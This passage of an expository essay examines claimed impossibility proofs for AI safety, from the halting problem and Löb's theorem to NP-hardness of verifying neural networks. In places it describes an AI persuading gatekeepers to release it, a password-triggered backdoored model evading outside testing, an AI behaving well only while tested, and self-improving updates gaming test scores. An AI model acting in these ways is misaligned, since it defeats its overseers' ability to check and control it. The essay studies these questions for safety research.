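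The checker doesn't have to simulate the program either. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the machine in isolation and predict the consequences. Their proof never uses this claim, and the van checker is a counterexample to it for a simple kind of harm. The checker can even approve a program that includes an interpreter for running any other program, if the interpreter can't access the unconditional instruction.

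Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, told the Max Planck Society that the problem in effect makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That fairly describes an algorithm that must always give the right answer and might never finish. The van checker is usable because it gives up on programs it can't settle. The paper allows for approximate solutions and concludes that developers must accept, at best, a very small but nonzero error rate. If they refuse to run any program that gets a "don't know", they can limit the errors to rejecting harmless programs.

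A checker that always outputs "don't know" is also sound, but a useful one must approve some program that is worth running. Alfonseca and colleagues have a stronger reply to the idea of a useful checker. They point out that formal verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. A machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, a general programming language and the state of the world as its input, and they think these needs make the restrictions unworkable.

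CSER replies that even a very capable AI could be built not to execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. But many of today's AI agents routinely write and run new programs, so developers seem unlikely to give up this ability. They could more realistically restrict what those programs can do to the outside world, or how long they can run. If an agent must stop every program after ten minutes, it no longer matters whether the program would have run forever.

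A more serious difficulty is that no real programming language has a "harm people" instruction. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that one exists, which makes the checker's job easier than it would be in practice. A van's doors are either open or closed, but an AI that gives financial advice can do good or harm with the same operation, printing text. A checker that rejected every program containing that operation would approve nothing useful. Developers need a better specification and a better checker, and the halting problem doesn't determine whether they can find them.

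### Whether Rice's theorem applies to safety

Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He argues that Rice's theorem doesn't in general apply to the traits people want in an AI, such as being intelligent, contained or moral, because these depend on how the AI works as well as on its outputs.

Fox separates functions from the machines that compute them. A *property* is a set of functions, so it depends only on which outputs go with which inputs. A *trait* is a set of machines. Two machines that compute the same function always share their properties, but their traits can differ, since one may be faster or have fewer states. Fox calls a trait semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every other machine that computes the same function has it too. An example is "never outputs the number 7". All other traits, such as "has exactly ten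 states", are syntactic.

Rice's theorem applies to semantic traits, which are undecidable unless every machine has them or none does. The theorem doesn't settle whether syntactic traits are decidable. Whether a machine has ten states is easy to decide, but other syntactic traits are undecidable, as Fox acknowledges. One example is being both harmless and made up of an even number of instructions. This trait is syntactic because adding a single idle instruction can change whether a machine has it. But a checker for it could also check for harmlessness, since anyone could add an idle instruction when the number was odd.

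Fox then argues that the traits people care about are probably syntactic. A contained machine must not output classified information, by which he means anything that people would not want a powerful AI to reveal. It must also not leak this information while it works, for instance by writing a secret in its memory and erasing it before giving a harmless answer. Two machines can have identical outputs even if only one of them leaks secrets this way.

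His argument about moral machines relies on speed. He imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. A program that reached the right decision an hour later would not be moral in any useful sense. He therefore conjectures that every moral machine meets some time limit. Any trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, because adding pointless loops can make a machine miss the limit without changing its outputs.

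Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle these cases. His point is a good criticism of one passage in which Alfonseca and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no algorithm can recognise intelligence. As he observes, people might well judge ChatGPT less intelligent if it took a year to answer each question.

But their main theorem doesn't use Rice's theorem. It reduces the halting problem directly to harm, and a direct reduction can work for syntactic traits too. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, but it remains undecidable when his second condition is added. Suppose a program simulates a machine T and outputs a secret if T stops. If the simulation leaks nothing, the program is contained exactly when T runs for ever. T's computation doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a secret, because the halting problem is undecidable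 even for machines that store only two whole numbers.

Requiring machines to answer within a time limit doesn't make morality decidable either, if the limit grows with the length of the input. A moral machine can be modified so that, before answering, it simulates a program T for as many steps as its input has symbols. If T has stopped by then, the machine recommends something monstrous, and otherwise it gives its usual answer. If the limit leaves enough time for the simulation, the machine always answers in time. But it is moral on every input exactly when T never stops, so no algorithm can decide which of these machines are moral. With gibberish in place of the monstrous answer, the same argument shows that no algorithm can decide which machines are intelligent.

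The conclusion changes if the limit is a fixed number of steps, as on the bus. A machine that must answer within a million steps can read at most a million symbols of input, so there are only finitely many cases to check. If people could agree on which answers are moral, morality would then be decidable in principle, whether it is a semantic or a syntactic trait.

Fox also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-playing experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked three out of five human gatekeepers into letting him out. Fox takes these as a reason to suspect that containment is undecidable even if it is syntactic. The experiments are better evidence that an AI could escape by persuading people, which is a separate question from whether an algorithm could predict the escape.

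His formalism is more useful as advice to designers than as a refutation. The van checker works because it tests a syntactic property of the program's text instead of the semantic question of whether the doors ever open at speed. Developers can look for other syntactic properties that are easy to check and guarantee the behaviour they want. Melo, Máximo and colleagues do something similar when they build AIs only from operations already proved aligned.

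### Computers with finite memory

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs without new input or randomness, each state determines the next, so returning to an earlier state makes it repeat the same sequence forever. A program still running after 2ⁿ steps must have repeated a state and will never stop. A larger computer can therefore solve the halting problem for the smaller one by running the program for up to 2ⁿ steps and checking whether it stops.

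The same method works for a system that receives input. The checker starts from the system's first state, lists every state that any input could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It checks at most 2ⁿ states before it either finds a harmful one or shows that the system cannot reach one.

A device with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. With 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, it has around 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states is roughly 40 billion digits long. An AI that can save notes to other machines or rent more servers has even more states, because n must include all the memory it can reach. The objection is mathematically correct, but by itself it only shows that a method exists in principle, and nobody could ever use that method.

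Deciding whether any given program with n bits of memory ever stops is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. No fast (polynomial-time) method can decide this for every such program unless P equals PSPACE, which few specialists believe.

Moving to finite machines still changes the argument, because a check that is infeasible in the worst case can have shortcuts in other cases. Consider a program that counts from 1 to 10³⁰ and then stops. At a billion steps a second it would run for about 32 trillion years, yet anyone who reads the code can see that it will stop. The checker needs 2ⁿ steps only if it knows nothing about how the program works.

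### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Some defenders of the impossibility claim reply that even with finite hardware, safety is undecidable if the guarantee has to cover *all possible* finite hardware. They rely on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with some relations between them, such as twelve towns and a list of which pairs have a road between them. A first-order sentence is a statement about such objects that uses only the relations and words like "every", "some", "and" and "not", such as "Every town has a road to some other town." A program can check whether a sentence is true in any one structure by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

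The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence which says that the machine starts correctly, follows its rules at each step, and eventually stops. The objects stand for moments in time and cells on the tape, and the relations record which symbol is in which cell at each moment. If the machine stops, its run is finite, so some finite structure makes the sentence true. If it never stops, no finite structure does, so the sentence's negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that decides which sentences are true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

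No algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in all finite structures, even with unlimited time. A program can search larger and larger structures for one in which a sentence is false, but if the sentence is true in all of them, the search never ends. The same problem arises in checking whether an AI will ever betray its owners, because running the AI would reveal a betrayal but could go on forever if there is none.

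The theorem is sound, but it applies only when both the size of the structures has no upper limit and one algorithm has to handle every sentence. It doesn't apply to a single computer with a fixed amount of memory, which is one finite structure, so exhaustive search can settle any first-order sentence about it. Those who use the theorem against AI safety accept this. The theorem also doesn't apply to all computers up to a given size, however large, because there are only finitely many of them. Whether a first-order sentence holds for every computer with up to a trillion terabytes of memory is decidable, though brute force would be hopelessly slow.

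People can prove individual statements even without an upper limit on size. The earlier proof about the circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers never uses the number 64, so it covers adding circuits of every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that would prove or disprove every statement.

The defenders fall back on the argument that, even on a fixed machine, checking is PSPACE-hard in the worst case if the specification language is expressive enough. They compare it to chess, which is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to examine. However, PSPACE-hardness describes how difficulty grows over a family of problems, such as chess on n × n boards. It cannot show that one game on an 8 × 8 board, or one AI with one specification, is hard. The number of positions is a good reason to expect brute force to fail, but size alone doesn't rule out a short proof.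 For example, a circuit for adding two 128-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, yet the proof for the 64-bit circuit also covers it.

They use the two results to derive a trilemma, in which no verification method can be sound, complete and fast for all systems. The van checker is consistent with this because it is sound and fast but not complete.

The finite-memory objection doesn't address AIs that rewrite their own code, which may change after somebody has checked them. Under fairly general conditions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its next rewrite will preserve a given safety property. Developers could install a new version only if a sound checker approves it, and otherwise keep the old one. Every installed version would then be safe, as long as none of them could alter the checker or install code without its approval. However, the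 AI would miss some harmless improvements that the checker could not verify as safe.

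## Proofs from self-reference about trust and prediction

A sound checker can keep a self-rewriting AI safe, but somebody first has to establish that it is sound. If the AI does this itself, it has to prove something about its own reasoning, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such proofs have limits. Some writers conclude from this that people cannot trust an advanced AI, or that an AI cannot trust the successors it builds.

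### What a formal system can prove about itself

A formal system consists of axioms, which are starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A proof is a finite series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a program can check it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

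In his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel proved that every consistent system S that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can recognise, leaves some true statement unproved. Numbers can encode text, so statements about numbers can also describe proofs. Gödel used this to build a sentence G that is true exactly when S has no proof of G. If S proved G, it could reproduce the check of that proof, so it would also prove "S has a proof of G". This contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.

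This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S can prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent S cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. A stronger system may prove that S is consistent, but if the stronger system is itself consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency either.

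Martin Löb published a more general result in 1955. In the form that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives, it covers any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. If S proves "if S has a proof of X, then X is true", then S proves X. The proof uses another self-referential sentence:

1. Suppose that S proves "if S has a proof of X, then X".
2. Build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if S has a proof of L, then X".
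3. If S has a proof of L, it can also prove that it has one, and by combining the two it gets a proof of X. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S has a proof of L, then S has a proof of X".
4. Together with step 1, this gives "if S has a proof of L, then X". That is L itself, so S has now proved L.
5. S can confirm that it has a proof of L. By L, X follows.

A system can therefore prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which X is a falsehood such as "0 = 1".

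### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

At the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, two computer scientists applied this kind of argument to AI. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
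- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their main example is the task of judging whether a program stops on every input. For any system A that attempts this task, they construct what they call the Gödel program:

1. Its input is a program P and a log, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A examining P.
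2. It checks whether the log is genuine and ends with the verdict "always stops". If not, the Gödel program stops at once.
3. Otherwise it runs P on this same input and then outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because checking a log takes finite time and step 3 runs P only if A has correctly judged that P always stops. But A cannot give this verdict about the Gödel program itself. If it did, someone could give the Gödel program its own text and the log of that verdict. The program would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible, so it would never finish and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know". A human who trusts A can follow this argument to conclude that the program always stops, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

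The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on the definition of trust. A can also prove that, if A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops. It lacks only the premise, which the humans are allowed to assume. Panigrahy and Sharan count this assumption as trust whether it comes from a proof or from testing. But someone who trusts A because it has passed a million tests has strong evidence that the Gödel program stops, not a proof. Someone who has derived A's accuracy from stronger axioms does have a proof, and engineers could build a second system that uses those axioms. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the second system would have its own Gödel program. So would any person whose reasoning a program could reproduce.

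The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that Gödel sentences are true and so can do mathematics that no machine can. Critics reply that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this dispute by making a narrower claim, which applies only to systems that are both accurate and trusted. They say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

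Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, because a system fails it by missing a single problem that some human can solve, and most mathematicians would fail it too. The paper defends the definition with the example of a chess program that struggles with positions most players find easy, which does suggest that the program lacks something. Failing on the Gödel program is less worrying, since someone has to build that program from A's own code to defeat A. The paper accepts that A might still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but says that self-referential cases could arise in practice once systems are general enough to call themselves.

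The problem remains even if A only has to be approximately right. Suppose A may answer "halts" with any probability within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. A program can run A on its own code many times, then loop if A answers "halts" in more than half of the runs and stop if it does so in fewer. Any positive probability that A gives is then badly wrong, so A can never answer "halts", even though the program halts at least 99% of the time.

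The proof also works with a time limit, which matters because real computers are finite. For any limit of T steps, a program can run A on itself and stop only if A answers that the program won't stop within T steps. If A is accurate, we can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't stop within the limit, but A can't give this answer without running for nearly T steps.

The extension most relevant to safety is a system A that judges whether programs are harmful. The corresponding program does harm if A approves it and something harmless otherwise. An accurate A never approves it, so the program is harmless. People who trust A know this, but A cannot approve it. Like the van checker, A is sound but not complete, and a company could use it every day without noticing the gap. Of the three properties, the company needs accuracy and well-founded trust, but not a checker that matches humans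 on every conceivable program.

### Whether an AI can prove its successor safe

An AI that improves itself has a harder problem, because it has to trust a system at least as capable as itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

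Suppose a van scheduler takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. Before it hands over to a faster scheduler that follows the same rule, it must prove that whatever the new scheduler does will be safe. The new scheduler will act only on a proof in S, so the old one must prove in S, for every action the new one might consider, that if S has a proof that the action is safe, then the action is safe. But by Löb's theorem, if S proves this for an action, then S already proves that the action is safe. A scheduler that could prove this for every such action would therefore approve all of them, including the dangerous ones.

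The old scheduler can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent in the sequence can then prove strictly less than the one that built it. For example, let S₁ be arithmetic plus the assumption that everything arithmetic proves is true, let S₂ add the assumption that everything S₁ proves is true, and so on. A scheduler that reasons in S₁₀ can approve one that reasons in S₉. After ten handovers, which were supposed to improve the AI, the scheduler has only ordinary arithmetic and still cannot approve a successor as strong as itself.

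The difficulty comes from giving the successor general permission to act, rather than approving one particular action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) draws this distinction and suggests restricting the successor to proving theorems. The original agent would take all the actions and could check each proof itself. An AI that edits its own code could be barred from changing certain parts. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* similarly prefers research on systems with a "fixed meta level", in which part of the learning algorithm never changes but the rest can become very powerful. These restrictions avoid the obstacle but leave the agent less free to improve, and it still needs people to vouch for the fixed part.

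Other proposals change the logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. *Paradoxes of rational agency* calls the constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three assumptions about knowledge and belief. Roughly, an agent knows whatever it can prove, knows the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows it. Many standard models of rational agents include all three assumptions and become inconsistent once the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid this. An agent built on them would still need to show that they are strong enough for the proofs it has to make.

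Löb's theorem can also help programs trust each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the opponent will cooperate. If the limit is large enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate, even though each requires a proof that the other will. This works because the programs can prove that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists. This result covers only one action by an identical copy, which is much less than proving that a more capable successor will always act safely.

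This obstacle depends on the AI accepting nothing less than proof. Developers of today's self-improving systems don't require it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes coding agents that edit their own code, while the developers' software favours versions that score well on programming tests. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, but a version's test scores turned out to be a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do.

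Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study this kind of testing in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They prove that no gate, meaning a program that must accept or reject each proposed update, accepts all the real improvements and nothing else. Their proof uses an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. They acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. A less obvious result is that a gate must sometimes fail even if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals and can read the code that produces the list.

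The guarantees hold again if each test has a time limit and the list is finite, because the gate can then run every candidate. But they cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers true performance. A delivery company could see a similar problem if it tested each new scheduler on one simulated week. Each version might save a few more minutes by postponing more repairs, and the breakdowns would begin in the second week. This is a more practical warning for developers than the self-referential update, because the failure can happen without anyone designing it.

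### From undecidable behaviour to inevitable misalignment

The most widely reported recent claim of impossibility goes further than any of these results. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2026) claims to prove that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI is mathematically impossible. It proposes managing misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it. The senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London.

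*Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* gives a proof about convergence in its Supplementary Information. An agent converges if its answer to every input eventually stops changing as the agent learns or adapts. As with HaltHarm, the reduction uses an agent that simulates a Turing machine M, keeps changing its answer while M runs, and gives a constant answer once M stops. The proof correctly shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it converges.

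The supplement then concludes that steering an AI's behaviour is "equally impossible for exactly the same reason". This doesn't follow, because anyone can make such an agent converge by adding a rule that it must repeat its thousandth answer for ever. The rule works whether or not M stops. Forcing a particular agent to do something can be easy even though predicting what an arbitrary agent will do is impossible in general.

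Convergence is also a poor measure of alignment, since an agent can converge on giving the same dangerous advice forever, and a helpful assistant that never stops learning may not converge. Harm and betrayal, which the earlier reductions from the halting problem used, are closer to what people mean by misalignment.

The argument from Gödel has a similar gap. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the argument more fully. In this version, a general AI must be able to carry out any computation, so it will meet true statements that its formal system cannot prove. It will have to handle them with rules of thumb or outside data, which makes it unpredictable. Any larger system that people use to control it will also be incomplete, so no finite series of controls can guarantee alignment. A program can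 decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition without multiplication, but according to the paper this arithmetic is too limited for general intelligence.

But incompleteness means only that *some* true statements have no proof. It gives no reason to think that "this scheduler never opens the doors of a moving van" is one of them. An agent can also leave a statement undecided and take no action that depends on it. And, as with the web browser, the range of computations a system can perform doesn't determine what it can do to the world.

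Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same undecidability but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue for building AIs from operations already proved aligned, and they add a requirement that the AI always reach a final state after finitely many steps.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* described the paper as claiming that "perfect guaranteed alignment" is impossible. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* went further, suggesting that if the paper is right, researchers who think alignment is achievable in principle are pursuing a target that doesn't exist. The proof supports neither statement, because it rules out only a universal test for convergence.

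### Setting several AIs against one another

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose that developers deliberately give AI agents different objectives, an approach they call agentic neurodivergence. One agent might try to produce the best outcomes, another to follow moral rules, another to find the truth and another to explore new ideas. The agents would cooperate where their aims overlap and obstruct each other elsewhere, so that none could dominate.

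The supplement argues that if the agents' objectives are unrelated, the probability that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially with their number. If each of ten agents independently had a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten would is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one would is 65%, so the benefit depends on whether the others can stop it. Independence is also doubtful when companies train their models on much the same text, and the supplement suggests that shared biases in training data may explain similarities between the models. The proposal also conflicts with the paper's claim that steering is impossible, because giving agents chosen objectives is a form of steering.

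They tested the idea with ten debates on ethical topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, held once with a group of proprietary models and once with a group of open ones. The models took turns commenting, and each had a memory of the last ten comments. At set points in each debate, provocateurs tried to break up any emerging consensus. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The two groups produced 1,029 comments in all.

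Software then measured each comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity. The researchers combined these into an "opinion stability index", weighting meaning at 0.4 and tone and complexity at 0.3 each, and counted a sharp drop in the index as a change of opinion. They attributed the change to a provocateur if its comments were close enough in time and meaning, or if the changes followed shifts in its argument.

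| | Proprietary group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok-2, LLaMA | Qwen, Phi, CodeLlama, openchat |
| Provocateurs | One human expert | Two AI models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama |
| Largest number of distinct clusters of ideas | 5 | Over 12 |
| Changes of opinion due to provocateurs, per model and topic | Few, at most 1–2 | Often, up to 3–5 |
| Most easily influenced model | LLaMA | openchat |

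Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open group's greater diversity makes it more resilient. The experiment cannot show this, because it did not test how often either group would stop a harmful plan. The open models' frequent changes of opinion could just as well be a weakness. The two provocateurs argued for extreme positions, and other models came to accept or tolerate some of their arguments. In a real system, that might mean one bad agent had corrupted the rest.

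The comparison between the groups is also unreliable. They differed in their models and in the number and kind of provocateurs, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. According to the supplement, the second provocateur probably contributed to the variability. The "proprietary" group included LLaMA, which anyone can download from Meta. ChatGPT classified the comments by risk, and only the study's own researchers checked the automatic measurements. ScienceBlog added that ten ethical debates provide little evidence about AI systems that run infrastructure or make medical decisions.

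These results neither support nor undermine the theorem, which concerns whether every possible agent settles down over an unlimited time. Each debate ended after at most 50 comments. The results are slight evidence against the claim that trying to enforce alignment is futile. The proprietary models mostly kept to positions that protected people despite the provocations, and the authors credit the safety measures that companies had built into them.

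### Trusting a system whose moves nobody can predict

The informal argument behind these papers is that people cannot predict a system much smarter than themselves, and so cannot trust it. Many find this persuasive without any theorem. ScienceBlog makes a stronger version of the first claim, that a powerful AI's behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

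Irreducible behaviour can still have predictable features. Finding a very distant digit of pi requires computing it, but we already know that it will be between 0 and 9. A strong chess program is a better comparison. An opponent who could predict its every move could play just as well, so a program that reliably wins must be partly unpredictable to the players it beats. They can still predict that it will win. They can also predict that it will make only legal moves, because the software that runs the board rejects any others.

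Both predictions depend on knowing something other than the moves. The opponent expects to lose because the program is skilled and is trying to win. If it were equally likely to be trying to lose, its skill would make the result less certain, because a strong program is also good at losing on purpose. Developers, however, are unsure what a capable AI is aiming for. Its good behaviour so far is weaker evidence than a chess program's record, because an AI with an aim its developers didn't intend might still have reasons to behave well during testing.

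Chess also differs from most work in that any legal way of winning is acceptable. A company that asks an AI to cut delivery times cares how it does so. The company doesn't need to predict the routes, but it does need assurance about certain features of them, such as the vans' speed near schools. That assurance may come from a limit that the AI cannot override, like the rules of chess, or from knowing that the AI cares about the children too. The argument from unpredictability shows that developers cannot get this assurance by foreseeing each action.

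*Bounded Alignment* (2025) accepts that people will never have complete control of a general AI, and proposes a lower standard, that its behaviour be almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. The paper argues that people should expect no more of such an AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. This comparison fairly answers the demand for perfect prediction, since patients trust surgeons without being able to predict each cut. But patients also rely on long experience of how humans behave, and a surgeon who goes wrong can harm only a few people before colleagues step in. Developers would need another basis for the same confidence in an AI that is unlike any human and runs in many copies at once.

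## Proofs that checking a neural network takes too long

Checking a neural network is hard because it has so many possible inputs. The halting problem is not the obstacle, since a single pass through a network always finishes. Some writers argue that no clever method can avoid the difficulty, and they rely on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple networks is NP-hard. Unlike the popular claim about delivery routes, this result is supported by a reduction from a known NP-hard problem to the problem of checking a network.

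### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The proof uses a common building block of neural networks called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

The hard problem is 3-SAT. Each of its conditions, or clauses, involves three true-or-false variables, as in "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a simplified version of the reduction works as follows:

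1. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", compute y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). If all three variables are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. If at least one variable is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1.
2. If a clause contains "not x₃", use 1 − x₃ in place of x₃.
3. Add up the y values of all m clauses. The total is the number of clauses that the input satisfies.
4. Ask the checker whether any input makes the network output m. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

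If the network also accepts numbers between 0 and 1, setting every variable to ½ gives a total of m for any puzzle, even one with no solution, because three halves add up to more than 1. Adding the term max(0, 2x − 1) − x for each variable fixes this. The term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so only a solution reaches m. If the puzzle has no solution, and each clause involves three different variables, no input scores above m − 1. Because of this gap of 1, small rounding errors cannot change the answer.

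A 3-SAT puzzle with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network with 250 ReLUs in a single layer. A polynomial-time checker for such networks would also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

Now suppose that the network opens a van's doors whenever its output reaches m. The network is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If it is dangerous, an input that opens the doors is a short proof of that. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that exists for every safe network, because safety is a claim about all inputs. Finding a dangerous input is therefore NP-complete, and confirming that there is none is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in coNP. A fast method for either would give a fast method for the other.

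The reduction is sound, but it concerns the worst case in an infinite family of networks. The networks it produces encode logic puzzles. Training on delivery records seems unlikely to produce such a network, though nobody has proved that trained networks are easier to check. Solvers can often handle even these puzzles, although some practical cases still take exponential time, as Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) note in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*.

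### The same result for transformers

Today's chatbots are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which combines information from different words, followed by an ordinary network of the kind just described. The attention step can collect the 0s and 1s in a prompt, and the ordinary network can then add up the clauses. Checking a transformer is therefore NP-hard too, even if it has only one layer. Many commercial models use a smoother curve than the ReLU, but it can approximate a ReLU closely enough because m and m − 1 differ by 1.

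*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites several proofs that transformers can carry out any computation if they have, for example, unlimited numerical precision or unlimited room for intermediate text. Under such conditions Rice's theorem applies, and checking becomes undecidable. But Agarwal accepts that these conditions don't hold for the language models companies deploy, which have finite precision and can take in only a fixed amount of text at once. For those models, Agarwal relies on NP-hardness instead.

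### What testing from outside can miss

Agarwal argues that two separate barriers stop anyone from certifying alignment. The "semantic barrier" is the difficulty of working out what a system computes, which follows from the NP-hardness result and Rice's theorem. The "statistical barrier" is that a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system could behave perfectly on all of them.

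Agarwal illustrates the second barrier with a family of tiny systems. Each takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than some threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs from both, so it must either approve the misaligned system, which makes it unsound, or reject the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

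n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the border between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound checker must reject all the aligned systems in the gap, which occupy half of it. This calculation assumes that the border can be moved after the tests are chosen. Someone who already knows that the border is at 0.05 can test x = 0.05. An output of 1 shows that θ is below 0.05, so this single test correctly judges every system in the family except the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05.

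A bigger problem is that Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof treats the checker as if it could only run tests. A checker could read θ from the system's code and compare it with 0.05, so it would be sound, complete and fast. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. That is wrong for the networks in the reduction, because a fast method could then work out from the weights whether any input opens the doors.

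The statistical barrier applies to people who can only test a system from outside. Suppose a scheduler behaves well until someone sends it a secret password of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 600 billion years. A regulator who sees only the scheduler's replies has little chance of finding the password. The developers have the weights, so this proof doesn't apply to them, although they may struggle to understand what the weights do.

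From the two barriers Agarwal derives the trilemma between soundness, completeness and tractability (here, finishing in polynomial time) that other writers drew from Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Any two of the three are possible:

| Property given up | Agarwal's example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | The right answer, but after exponential time in the worst case |
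| Completeness | Tools that calculate bounds, such as α-β-CROWN | No bad network gets approval, but some good ones don't either |
| Soundness | A checker that approves everything | Every good network gets approval, and so does every bad one |

The trilemma holds for neural networks if P and NP differ. Its proof relies only on the semantic barrier, so the flaw in the other proof doesn't affect it. As with the van checker, the second row is the useful one for developers. They can also ask for a guarantee that covers only a limited range of inputs, which is what Agarwal says the bounding tools provide.

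Agarwal puts common training methods, including those that reward a model for answers people rate highly, in the same class as the third row. These methods train a model rather than check it, though such training proves nothing about how the model will respond to new inputs.

### Whether safety has to be exact

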